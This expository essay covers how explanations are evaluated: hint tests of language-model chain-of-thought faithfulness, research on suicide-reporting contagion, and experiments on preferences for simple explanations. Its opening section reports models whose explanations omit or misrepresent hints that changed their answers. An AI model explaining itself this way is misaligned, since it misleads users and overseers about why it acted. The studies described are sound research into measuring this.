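A self-explanation has no scores to rank, so researchers test it by adding a hint to the model's prompt. They first ask a language model a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers it. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and check whether its explanation mentions the hint. The hint serves as ground truth because the researchers know that adding it changed the answer.

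The score is the share of these cases in which the explanation acknowledges the hint. An explanation that doesn't acknowledge it fails, because it has left out something that changed the answer. Passing shows only that the explanation reported one known influence, and it may have left out others.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that cues in the prompt swayed models whose explanations didn't mention those cues. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. When hints had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

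Young then tested twelve open-weight models. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. People who read only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

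| Classifier | Explanations counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% |
| Search for set phrases, then a vote by three language models | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the second classifier counted 97.3% as faithful and the third 53.9%. A model might write that the professor suggests B, then present its choice of B as the result of its own calculation. That explanation mentions the hint but leaves out that the hint decided the answer. The choice of classifier also changed the rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the second classifier and seventh under the third. The third classifier's stricter standard seems closer to what a reader needs, because the reader wants to know why the model chose B.

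Hint tests may also become less informative as models improve, which Mayne and colleagues call the "vanishing signal problem". The test works only when a hint changes the answer, so a model that ignores bad hints leaves little to measure, even if its explanations are unfaithful in other ways. They quote the AI company Anthropic, which wrote in 2025 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

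### When the tests disagree

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the hint test on three small language models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed in every setting. They then ran two other tests on the failed explanations. In one, they replaced the model's written reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had contributed to it. More than 20% of the failed explanations passed this test in many settings, and 60% did in one. In the other, they made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For one of the three models, at least half of the explanations that could be tested contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

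Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint test fails to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. To support this, they had three models answer repeatedly. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in sixteen attempts, while the other two had less than a 50% chance. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or conveyed by black squares next to the answer.

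Every explanation leaves something out, as Jacovi and Goldberg also say, so the distinction is fair, but some omissions are worse than others. If the bank's explanation leaves out the postcode, the applicant is misled even if every factor it mentions had some influence. It also doesn't help much that a model would have mentioned the hint in one of sixteen explanations, since a reader usually sees only one.

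When tests disagree, researchers can try them on cases where they already know which explanation is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by giving two copies of a language model different false claims. One copy was told that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" faithfully explains the first copy's denial but not the second's. For the first copy, a good test should therefore score that explanation above "she is a lawyer".

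None of the seven tests beat chance on all four tasks for both models. The most reliable one rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. On a fact-checking task, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other.

These results may make the tests look worse than they are. The false facts didn't always take hold, and in one task the researchers' own check suggested that the facts hadn't taken hold in more than half the cases. A tie also counted as a failure, which hurt tests that can only give a yes or no result. Even so, a test that does well on one model and badly on another needs checking before anyone relies on it for a third. Sun also treats validating fidelity tests as an open problem.

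Testing an explanation against the model therefore still requires human judgement. People decide what replaces a deleted pixel, how to randomise the weights and what counts as acknowledging a hint. This differs from asking people for ratings, because researchers can publish these choices and others can repeat the test with different ones to see whether the result holds. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against demanding perfect fidelity, which they expect no method to achieve. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

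Some of the choices are easier when the explanation answers a contrastive question, such as why the bank rejected an applicant but approved a cousin who differs only in postcode. The tester can then replace the applicant's postcode with the cousin's instead of choosing between zero and an average. A heatmap usually doesn't include such a comparison, so the tester has to supply one.

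## The Werther effect and the case for judging by social consequences

A test on the model can show that an explanation is accurate, and an experiment can show that its readers understand it, but neither measures what happens to other people once the explanation spreads. Suicide researchers have tried to measure such effects for more than fifty years, because news about a suicide reaches a large public that includes people at risk.

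### The argument

Their research supplies part of an argument against relying on human ratings:

1. Readers prefer simple, vivid explanations.
2. A simple, vivid explanation can harm some of the people it reaches.
3. Readers' preferences therefore don't measure how socially desirable an explanation is.

The Werther effect is evidence only for the claim about harm, because a rise in suicides doesn't show what readers like. The evidence on their preferences comes from general psychology, such as experiments cited by Miller and colleagues in which people preferred simple explanations to more likely ones. *Human-friendly Explanations*, a textbook chapter on interpretable machine learning, adds that television news often names one cause, such as a weak defence when a team loses a match, but this doesn't show that viewers prefer such explanations. Neither source deals with news about suicide or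 tests whether people like vividness, so the claim about readers is an extrapolation.

The conclusion could hold even if readers had no special taste for simplicity, because an average rating can hide harm to a minority. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) cites a US survey in which 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Suppose 1,000 readers rate two accounts of a death from 1 to 5, and 40 of them have had such thoughts. Those 40 find the first account distressing and give it 1 and the second 5. The other 960 find the first more interesting and give it 5 and the second 4. The first account wins by 4.84 to 4.04, although every reader answered honestly and the vulnerable ones objected. In practice they might not object, since people don't always notice how a story affects them.

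It is unclear who first applied the Werther effect to explanations of machine-learning models. *Helping or Hurting?* (Soldaini, Walsh and colleagues, 2018), a language-processing paper, discusses the effect, but its aim was to predict whether replies in an online support forum would help a distressed user. According to Chrysostomou's review, the evaluation chapter of Anders Søgaard's 2021 textbook, *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, divides the methods into heuristics, human annotations and human experiments. Researchers usually use these methods to study only the model or the participants, so they would miss an effect on the wider public.

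### Suicides after a celebrity's death

The Werther effect takes its name from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself. Reports at the time claimed that young readers had followed his example, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. The sociologist David Phillips coined the term in 1974, in a study of US suicides between 1947 and 1968. Phillips examined 34 suicides of well-known people that newspapers had covered, and compared the monthly number of suicides around the time of each. Suicides rose after the publicity, and Phillips argued that the publicity was the cause.

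Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues later judged that study to have a serious risk of bias and left it out of their main analysis. They had found 31 studies that compared suicides before and after media reports, with a follow-up of no more than two months. They based their main results on the 20 studies with only a moderate risk of bias:

| Type of reporting | Studies | Deaths counted | Change in deaths | 95% confidence interval |
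|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 14 | All suicides | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| A celebrity's suicide, including the method | 11 | Suicides by the same method | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Suicide in general, for each extra article | 5 | All suicides | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |

In a country that normally has 1,000 suicides a month, a 13% rise means 130 more deaths. For comparison, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a 6% rise associated with the 2009 financial crisis, though over a longer period.

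Most news about suicide isn't about celebrities, so the result for general reporting matters just as much. On average, an extra article made no detectable difference. But the studies lumped all kinds of articles together, so the average may hide opposite effects. They also mostly looked only at the following day or week, and four of the five came from Taiwan or Hong Kong. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 14,638 Austrian articles that found higher suicide rates when there was more coverage. General reporting may therefore do harm too, but the evidence is much weaker than for reporting on celebrity suicides.

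Other studies of celebrity suicides vary widely in the size of the effect they found. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily figures from South Korea for 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose 16.4% within a day of the reports. A study of 109 celebrity suicides in Japan, cited in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021), found an immediate rise of 4.7%.

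The type of celebrity also matters. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found a 17% rise in studies of entertainers and an 8% rise in studies of other celebrities. Domaradzki reports that the suicides of famous villains and members of the economic elite don't seem to prompt imitation. In South Korea, people reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own sex. These patterns suggest that the harm depends partly on whether readers identify with the person who died.

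### Stories of people who came through

In Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, Papageno fears he has lost the woman he loves and considers suicide, until three boys remind him of alternatives. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues named the Papageno effect after him in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010) and looked for it in Austrian newspapers.

They collected 497 articles on suicide that the country's eleven largest papers had published in the first half of 2005. For each article, they identified the area where it reached more than a tenth of the population. They compared the suicide rate there in the week from publication with the rate in an earlier week. They skipped the seven days before publication because television or the internet might already have reported the story.

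Twenty-six articles were about someone who had considered suicide but not attempted it. These articles tended to precede a fall in the suicide rate (correlation −0.15), and the link remained when the researchers controlled for the articles' other features, the newspaper and the month. Repeated coverage of the same suicide and articles that repeated myths about suicide both tended to precede a rise.

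The researchers also sorted the articles statistically into four groups by content. After articles about mastering a crisis, the weekly suicide rate fell by an average of 0.08 deaths per 100,000 people. It rose by 0.14 after articles on research and statistics, and by 0.13 after articles that featured experts. The expert articles contained the most elements that guidelines recommend, such as corrections of myths and details of support services. If the articles caused these changes, well-informed explanations can do harm.

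That assumption is far from certain. In a region of a million people, 0.08 per 100,000 is less than one death. A correlation of −0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation. Articles published in the same area on the same day share the same result, so the study contains less independent evidence than 497 separate observations would. Newspapers may consult experts when suicides are already rising, and the researchers noted that the expert articles often contained sensational material too.

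Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems because they assign reading material by chance. According to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, a few such trials in the general population and online have suggested that stories of coping reduce suicidal thoughts. *Mental Health Coping Stories on Social Media* (Yuan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2018 trial found a protective effect even for educational articles featuring suicide researchers. That is some reason to doubt that the Austrian expert articles caused the rise. But the trials measured suicidal thoughts and the Austrian study counted deaths, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

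Yuan and colleagues studied 2,468 Twitter users who had replied to someone's story of coping with suicidal thoughts. They matched these users with similar users who hadn't, and compared both groups' posts over the two weeks before and after. The language of those who replied showed less stress and depression afterwards. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but people choose whether to reply, and those who do may already be feeling better.

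The people who benefit may also be a minority. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015), a laboratory experiment, found signs that portrayals of someone mastering a crisis help viewers who are more vulnerable. An average over the whole audience could miss such a benefit, and an average rating could miss a harm in the same way.

### Doubts about imitation

In *Suicide* (1897), one of the first large empirical studies of the subject, Émile Durkheim rejected imitation as an explanation of suicide rates. *What Quantitative Risk Modellers Can Learn from Durkheim's Study of Suicide* (Alaghmandan, 2026) describes how Durkheim, where possible, worked out what pattern a rival theory predicted and checked it against the statistics. If cold weather caused suicide, for instance, rates should have peaked in the coldest months, but they rose as the days grew longer. In the chapter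 on imitation, Durkheim argued that imitation should make suicide spread outwards from centres such as large cities, but maps of suicides showed no such pattern.

The maps are evidence against imitation as a main cause of the differences between places, but they don't show whether it has any effect. A story in a national newspaper can reach readers everywhere at once, so suicides that follow it needn't spread outwards from a city. Phillips instead looked at whether deaths rose after the date a story was published.

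A short-term rise in deaths doesn't prove that the total has increased over the longer term. Publicity might bring forward deaths that would have happened anyway, in which case the number would later fall. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded results with a follow-up of more than two months, so their figures can't rule this out. An earlier death would still be a harm, because it takes away the person's chance of recovering.

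Published studies may also exaggerate the effect. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found fewer studies with weak or null results than expected, which suggests that some remain unpublished. The estimated rise after celebrity suicides fell from 13% to 10% when they either added the studies with a serious risk of bias or kept only one of three studies about the same actor. An earlier review of 55 studies, which they criticise for ignoring study quality, reported a Werther effect in only 36% of the findings. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, found that most of 56 articles supported a link between media reports and suicidal behaviour, but warned of reporting bias. The effect after celebrity suicides is probably real, but it may well be smaller than 13%.

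The evidence on fiction is more disputed. In the television series *13 Reasons Why*, a teenage girl leaves recordings that explain her suicide, so the plot is an explanation with many causes. A 2017 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that internet searches about suicide increased after the series was released. A 2019 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* found more suicides than expected among Americans aged 10 to 19 in the three months after the release. Yet some studies of viewers found no association between watching the series and suicidal thoughts, and linked watching it to fewer depressive symptoms.

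These findings could all be correct. Death statistics include the few people who react worst, but they don't record who watched the series. Studies of viewers do, but they can easily miss a rare reaction, and viewers choose what to watch. The series could have comforted most of its audience and endangered a few. The dispute doesn't affect the estimates for news, since Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded fiction.

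### Why guidelines warn against single causes

The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish guidelines for journalists, which they last updated in 2023. One of the fourteen recommendations is not to oversimplify the reason for a suicide or reduce it to a single factor.

The simplest justification is accuracy. Yuan and colleagues note that suicide usually results from several connected factors. "He killed himself because he lost his job" is therefore at best a small part of the explanation. Scotti Requena and colleagues also value the recommendation because it counters misconceptions that can affect how people behave.

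A report that names a single cause might do harm by making suicide look like a normal response to a common problem. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues list this normalisation among the ways reports may lead to further deaths. If the story blames a job loss, someone who has just lost a job could see it as a precedent. A fuller account might mention an untreated illness or a lack of support, which would show that the death could have been prevented.

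This reasoning is plausible, but the Austrian study offers little support for it. The researchers recorded how each article dealt with the causes of suicide:

| Content of the article | Articles | Correlation with change in suicide rate | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life events linked to the suicide | 228 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| A single cause | 148 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| A quotation from a suicide note | 24 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
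| A claim that related social problems are increasing | 23 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Articles that gave a single cause had no significant link with suicide rates, and the weak correlation was with fewer deaths. Only the claim about growing social problems came close to a clear link, and that disappeared when Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues controlled for other features of the articles. The data are noisy, so single-cause explanations could still be harmful, but this direct test did not detect any harm.

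Other studies of the Werther effect don't fill the gap. None of those in the 2020 meta-analysis assessed how well the articles followed reporting guidelines. *Is the narrative the message?* covers 6,367 articles from Toronto and reports that suicides increased after articles with harmful narratives and decreased after those with protective ones. But it classed an article as harmful if it described a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide along with the method, regardless of how many causes the article gave for the suicide.

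The argument against human ratings is therefore weaker than it looks. There is good evidence that publicity about a celebrity's suicide can lead to further deaths, but there isn't good evidence that a simple explanation of the suicide makes this worse. An editor can conclude that a popular story may be dangerous to publish, but not that the explanation readers prefer is more dangerous than another explanation in an otherwise identical story.

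An experiment could test that claim directly. Researchers could write two versions of a story that differ only in whether they give one cause or several, and show them to different groups with clinicians supervising. They would ask which version people prefer, and separately measure each version's effect on readers' mood and thoughts.

Evidence on whether the guidelines work is mixed. Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared reporting or suicides before and after the release of guidelines. Articles became 16% more likely to follow the advice on single causes, with a confidence interval from 2% to 33%. Small studies with favourable results may have inflated that figure, and coders must judge what counts as oversimplifying. Only three of the studies looked at suicides, and their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a range from a 16% fall to an 11%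 rise. The biggest fall was in Austria, especially in regions where the guideline writers worked closely with journalists.

The guidelines seem to change what journalists write, but nobody has shown that avoiding single-cause explanations of suicide saves lives. The recommendation is still sound on grounds of accuracy.

### A harmful explanation can be true

Someone who cares about truth may object that an explanation's consequences don't affect whether it is correct. If a man did kill himself mainly because he had lost his job, copycat suicides wouldn't make that explanation false. A judge who marked it down for its effects would be confusing whether it is true with whether it does harm.

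The objection is right about truth, but it doesn't settle which explanation to publish. A journalist can truthfully mention the lost job, the illness, the lack of treatment or all three. The journalist therefore needs some way to choose among true accounts, and the likely effect on readers is a reasonable one. The same applies to the choice of story, since a report about someone who survived a crisis can be just as true as a report about someone who didn't.

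Accurate reporting on suicide is often also safer. Under the guidelines, journalists should educate the public with accurate information, and the Austrian articles that repeated myths tended to precede a rise in suicides, although there were only eleven. But journalists should also leave out some true details, including the method, the location and the contents of a suicide note. Readers can still understand why the person died without these details, so the explanation loses little.

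This reply fails when every true explanation has the same bad effect. In the loan example, the bank refused the applicant because of the postcode, and no other feature could have changed the decision. Suppose publishing this would stop everyone in the neighbourhood from applying for loans. The bank can add that residents have a right to complain, or tell the regulator first. It can't replace the postcode with "low income", because that would be a false answer to the applicant's question. We can use social consequences to choose among accurate explanations, and they may sometimes justify delay or silence, but they can't make an inaccurate explanation acceptable as an account of the model.

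Letting the explainer choose among true causes is also risky. An employer might prefer that a report on a worker's suicide mention illness and leave out bullying at work. That report could contain only true statements and even follow the advice on avoiding blame, while hiding something that other workers need to know. Anyone who judges explanations by their consequences would have to count the harm caused by omissions as well as by what is said.

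### People decide what counts as harm

The other main objection is that judging by consequences still relies on human judgement. Data can show that suicides rose after a report, but people have to decide that this is bad and how much it matters compared with the public's interest in the news.

People can use outcome data to correct their taste in explanations, even though they also choose which outcomes matter. A rater gives an opinion of the text, and every rater could admire a report that led to more suicides. In a study of consequences, researchers decide beforehand to count deaths, and the count doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the article.

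The reply works best when people agree about the outcome, as nearly everyone does about preventing suicide. But Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues point out that news reports may also affect stigma and whether people seek help, which their analysis didn't cover, so a report might improve one outcome and worsen another. Some journalists have also resisted the guidelines, arguing that the evidence isn't strong enough to justify changing how they report.

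There is much less agreement about the bank's explanation. The applicant wants the loan, and residents may want the practice exposed. The bank wants fewer complaints, while a regulator wants lenders to obey the law. Someone has to decide whose interests count before anyone can use data to judge which explanation had the best effects. If the bank decides, it can count its own convenience as a social benefit.

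Consequences are also hard to measure for a single explanation. Suppose a region normally has twelve suicides in four weeks. A 13% rise would add one or two, but chance often moves such a count by three or four. An editor could not tell from local figures whether last month's story did harm. Researchers can detect the effect only by combining many deaths and places, so their findings apply to a kind of report, such as coverage of an entertainer's suicide, rather than to a single story.

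Judging by social consequences therefore mostly produces general rules, which editors then apply to individual stories. A bank would need records of complaints, applications and lending from many neighbourhoods before it could write similar rules for its explanations.

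## Whether people prefer explanations that are true

If people reliably preferred true explanations to false ones, their ratings would be evidence of truth, and the case against human judges would be much weaker. The best-known experiments are narrower. They vary one feature of an explanation, such as how many causes it names, and test whether people judge explanations by that feature or by the evidence.

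### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine they were doctors treating an alien with two symptoms, sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the soreness and a Humel infection causes only the spots. The alien could therefore have Tritchet's syndrome alone, or Morad's disease and a Humel infection together. The students chose the explanation they found "most satisfying".

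When people knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. That was reasonable, because if each disease affected one in ten of 750 aliens, 75 would have Tritchet's syndrome, but only seven or eight would have both of the other diseases.

In the next experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how common each disease was. Tritchet's syndrome always affected about 50 aliens, while the other two varied. Suppose 225 aliens have Morad's disease and 210 have a Humel infection. If the two occur independently, the number of aliens with both is

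750 × (225 ÷ 750) × (210 ÷ 750) = 63

The pair of diseases is then 63 ÷ 50, or about 1.3 times, as likely as the single disease. Each student saw only one set of numbers and had to think of doing this calculation. A third experiment, with 108 students, replaced the written numbers with pictures of individual aliens testing positive or negative. The table gives the conditions for which Lombrozo reports percentages:

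| Likelihood of the pair relative to the single disease | Chose the single disease (written numbers) | Chose the single disease (pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 94% | 96% |
| 1.1 times | 89% | 59% |
| 1.5 times | 61% | not tested |
| 2 times | 67% | 56% |
| 10 times | 39% | 41% |

Someone who always picked the more likely explanation would choose the single disease only in the top row. Lombrozo used a more lenient standard, in which the share of students choosing an explanation should match its probability. By that standard, when the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single disease, 9% of students should have chosen the single disease, but about 40% did.

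The students didn't ignore the numbers, since fewer of them chose the single disease as it became less likely. They behaved as if it had a head start, which Lombrozo estimated by fitting a curve to the written version:

odds of choosing the single disease ≈ 4 × (probability of the single disease ÷ probability of the pair)

When the pair is twice as likely, the odds are 4 × ½ = 2 to 1, or 67%, which matches the observed result. The two explanations become equally popular when the pair is four times as likely. The head start has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 2.3 to 6. The formula assumes that students gave the probabilities their full weight. In the fitted curve, their weight is slightly lower, which puts the break-even point at about five times. The same calculation for the pictures gives about three and a half.

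Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted what people remembered. After seeing the pictures, the students estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while the others estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Students who chose the single disease didn't overestimate it this way when it was a likely explanation, so Lombrozo thinks the choice inflated their memory of its frequency, rather than the inflated memory leading to the choice.

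The size of the bias depends on the assumption that the diseases occurred independently. Nobody told the students whether they did, and some may have assumed otherwise. When Lombrozo asked twenty other students whether having one disease makes a second more or less likely, they split evenly. Anyone who thought that having one disease made the other less likely was right to want more evidence for the pair. The participants also all came from an elite university, and each percentage for the written version is based on only 18 of them.

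A fourth experiment shows that people can easily overcome the preference. Lombrozo repeated the case in which the pair was 1.5 times as likely, but added that about 73 aliens had both diseases. The share choosing the single disease fell from 61% to 17%. When students were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without the extra figure, the share was 46%, which was not a statistically significant change from 61%. Most of these students therefore seem to have wanted the likelier explanation rather than the more pleasing one, but misjudged which was likelier.

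### When simplicity is a good guide

Readers seldom have the figure that corrected the students, and without it, preferring fewer causes is reasonable. If diseases are independent and each has probability *p*, a pair has probability *p*². When *p* is one in ten, a single disease is ten times as likely as a pair, and each further cause divides the probability by ten again.

Simplicity has other advantages when people choose between theories. A complicated theory can fit chance patterns in the data and predict new cases badly, much as a curve bent to pass through every point on a graph will miss the next one. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, cite formal arguments that simplicity leads to more accurate inference, better predictions and more efficient learning. They note that these arguments often depend on particular formal systems, so none shows that the explanation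 with the fewest causes is always the best choice.

The defence is also weaker when causes tend to occur together. Someone who loses a job may become ill as a result, so the two occur together more often than the product of their separate frequencies. A reader who applies the Zorg reasoning to a suicide will be too quick to accept a single cause.

People don't always prefer simple explanations. In *Evaluating everyday explanations* (2017), Zemla and colleagues had people rate real explanations, many from a Reddit forum where users explain things in plain language. People preferred explanations with more causes, a finding that *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* also reports. In the Zorg example, either explanation fully accounts for the symptoms, but in ordinary life one cause is often not enough to produce the effect, and a second can make it seem less surprising.

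Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, describe this as a trade-off. Simple explanations are generally more probable before seeing the data, but complex ones often account for the data better. The arrangement of causes matters too. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the strongest preference for simplicity when people chose between one cause and two to explain two independent effects, as on Zorg. The preference was modest with only one effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. Lombrozo's design was therefore unusually favourable to simple explanations, and the factor of four shouldn't be applied to explanations in general.

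Preferring explanations with more causes doesn't make people reliable judges of truth, though. Adding a cause to an explanation can't make it more likely to be true, because the longer version is true only if the shorter one is. Lombrozo cites an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people estimated the chance that the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. They thought a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland was more probable than a break alone, although an invasion is only one of the ways a break could happen. The longer explanation may still be better for someone who wants to know more of the causes. We can't tell from a high rating whether the rater thought the explanation was more likely to be true or liked it for giving more causes.

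### Irrelevant neuroscience

People can also be impressed by material that explains nothing. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) used good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits "known to be involved in self-knowledge", which added nothing to either explanation.

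The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It didn't raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it than without it.

Later studies support a small effect. Scurich and Shniderman wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014) that attempts to replicate this study and another on brain images had largely failed. But a review by Bennett and McLaughlin, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2024), found a mild but statistically clear effect among lay people, according to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*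 (2024). The review combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants in total.

Väth and colleagues then ran their own online version with 430 people, from some without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. But a classroom test gave a different pattern. Over more than a decade, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the finding about shared knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2:

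| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

For this finding, one of the 18, the neuroscience made the good explanation less popular and hardly helped the bad one. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experimenter who picked a different finding could have reached a different conclusion.

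The small gap between good and bad explanations is more worrying for anyone who relies on ratings. On the online scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Some experts rated bad explanations a two or a three. Väth and colleagues found no clear sign that experts were better than others at telling the two apart, although they cite an earlier study in which experts rated good explanations at 1.53 and bad ones at −0.66. Expertise seems to protect people more consistently from irrelevant neuroscience than from circular reasoning.

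Researchers still disagree about why the neuroscience appeals to people. Pictures of brains are probably not the reason. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook) found little evidence that brain images have special influence, and *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) cites an experiment in which neuroscience text raised ratings but adding a picture didn't raise them further. Longer explanations tend to get higher ratings, though several studies found that length alone doesn't account for the appeal of neuroscience. People may also like explanations that refer to a more basic science, since a similar preference appears in other scientific fields.

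Readers' existing beliefs also affect their judgments. Scurich and Shniderman gave people a newspaper article about a neuroscience study and varied the study's result. Participants judged the study sound when the result agreed with their views and criticised it when it didn't. People could therefore give a true explanation poor ratings because they don't want to hear it, however clear it is.

### A reason without content

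The most famous experiment on empty reasons is also the weakest. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people at a university photocopier in New York and asked to go first. They gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

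| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people follow a script and agree to a request if it includes something worded like a reason, without attending to the content. When the favour was large, adding a reason that gave no information made no difference.

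Popular accounts often leave out the large favours and present "because" as a magic word. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that little data supports even the narrower claim that an empty reason works for small favours. The effect is a difference of five people, or 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, and it is one of many comparisons that the researchers could have reported. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the content of the reason does appear to have mattered. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis and could have unintentionally influenced the answers.

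In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) tried to repeat the result in two photocopier studies, with 42 and 96 people, and failed both times. In another study, people were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt really sick, so they were evidently listening. But Folkes changed some of the wording, so this is only a partial replication. Gelman reports that Langer and colleagues replied, "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not."

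Even a perfect replication of the copying experiment would reveal little about how people judge explanations. A person who lets a stranger copy five pages may have noticed that the reason was empty and decided that five pages weren't worth an argument. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites an experiment that gives better evidence, because its participants were evaluating explanations. They preferred explanations that included an empty label for the thing being explained.

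### The feeling of understanding

Some of these errors could arise because people judge an explanation by whether they feel they understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, tested how reliable that feeling is. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how they work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They then rated their understanding again and gave lower scores.

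People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which Rozenblit and Keil call the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found the drop again among 240 people who rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and re-rated all six. The drop was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes. Ratings also fell for things people hadn't explained. In one case, trying to explain a zipper led people to report knowing less about how snow forms.

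The snow result counts against the original interpretation, because failing to explain a zipper doesn't reveal a gap in what someone knows about snow. Part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. Some of it could come from asking twice, since people often give lower ratings the second time. Meyers and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments that included groups who explained nothing, and still concluded that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things.

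Some people may also have misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A participant who says they understand a can opener may truthfully mean that they can open a can. The first ratings would then be less of an illusion than they look, but still a poor measure of whether someone knows the mechanism.

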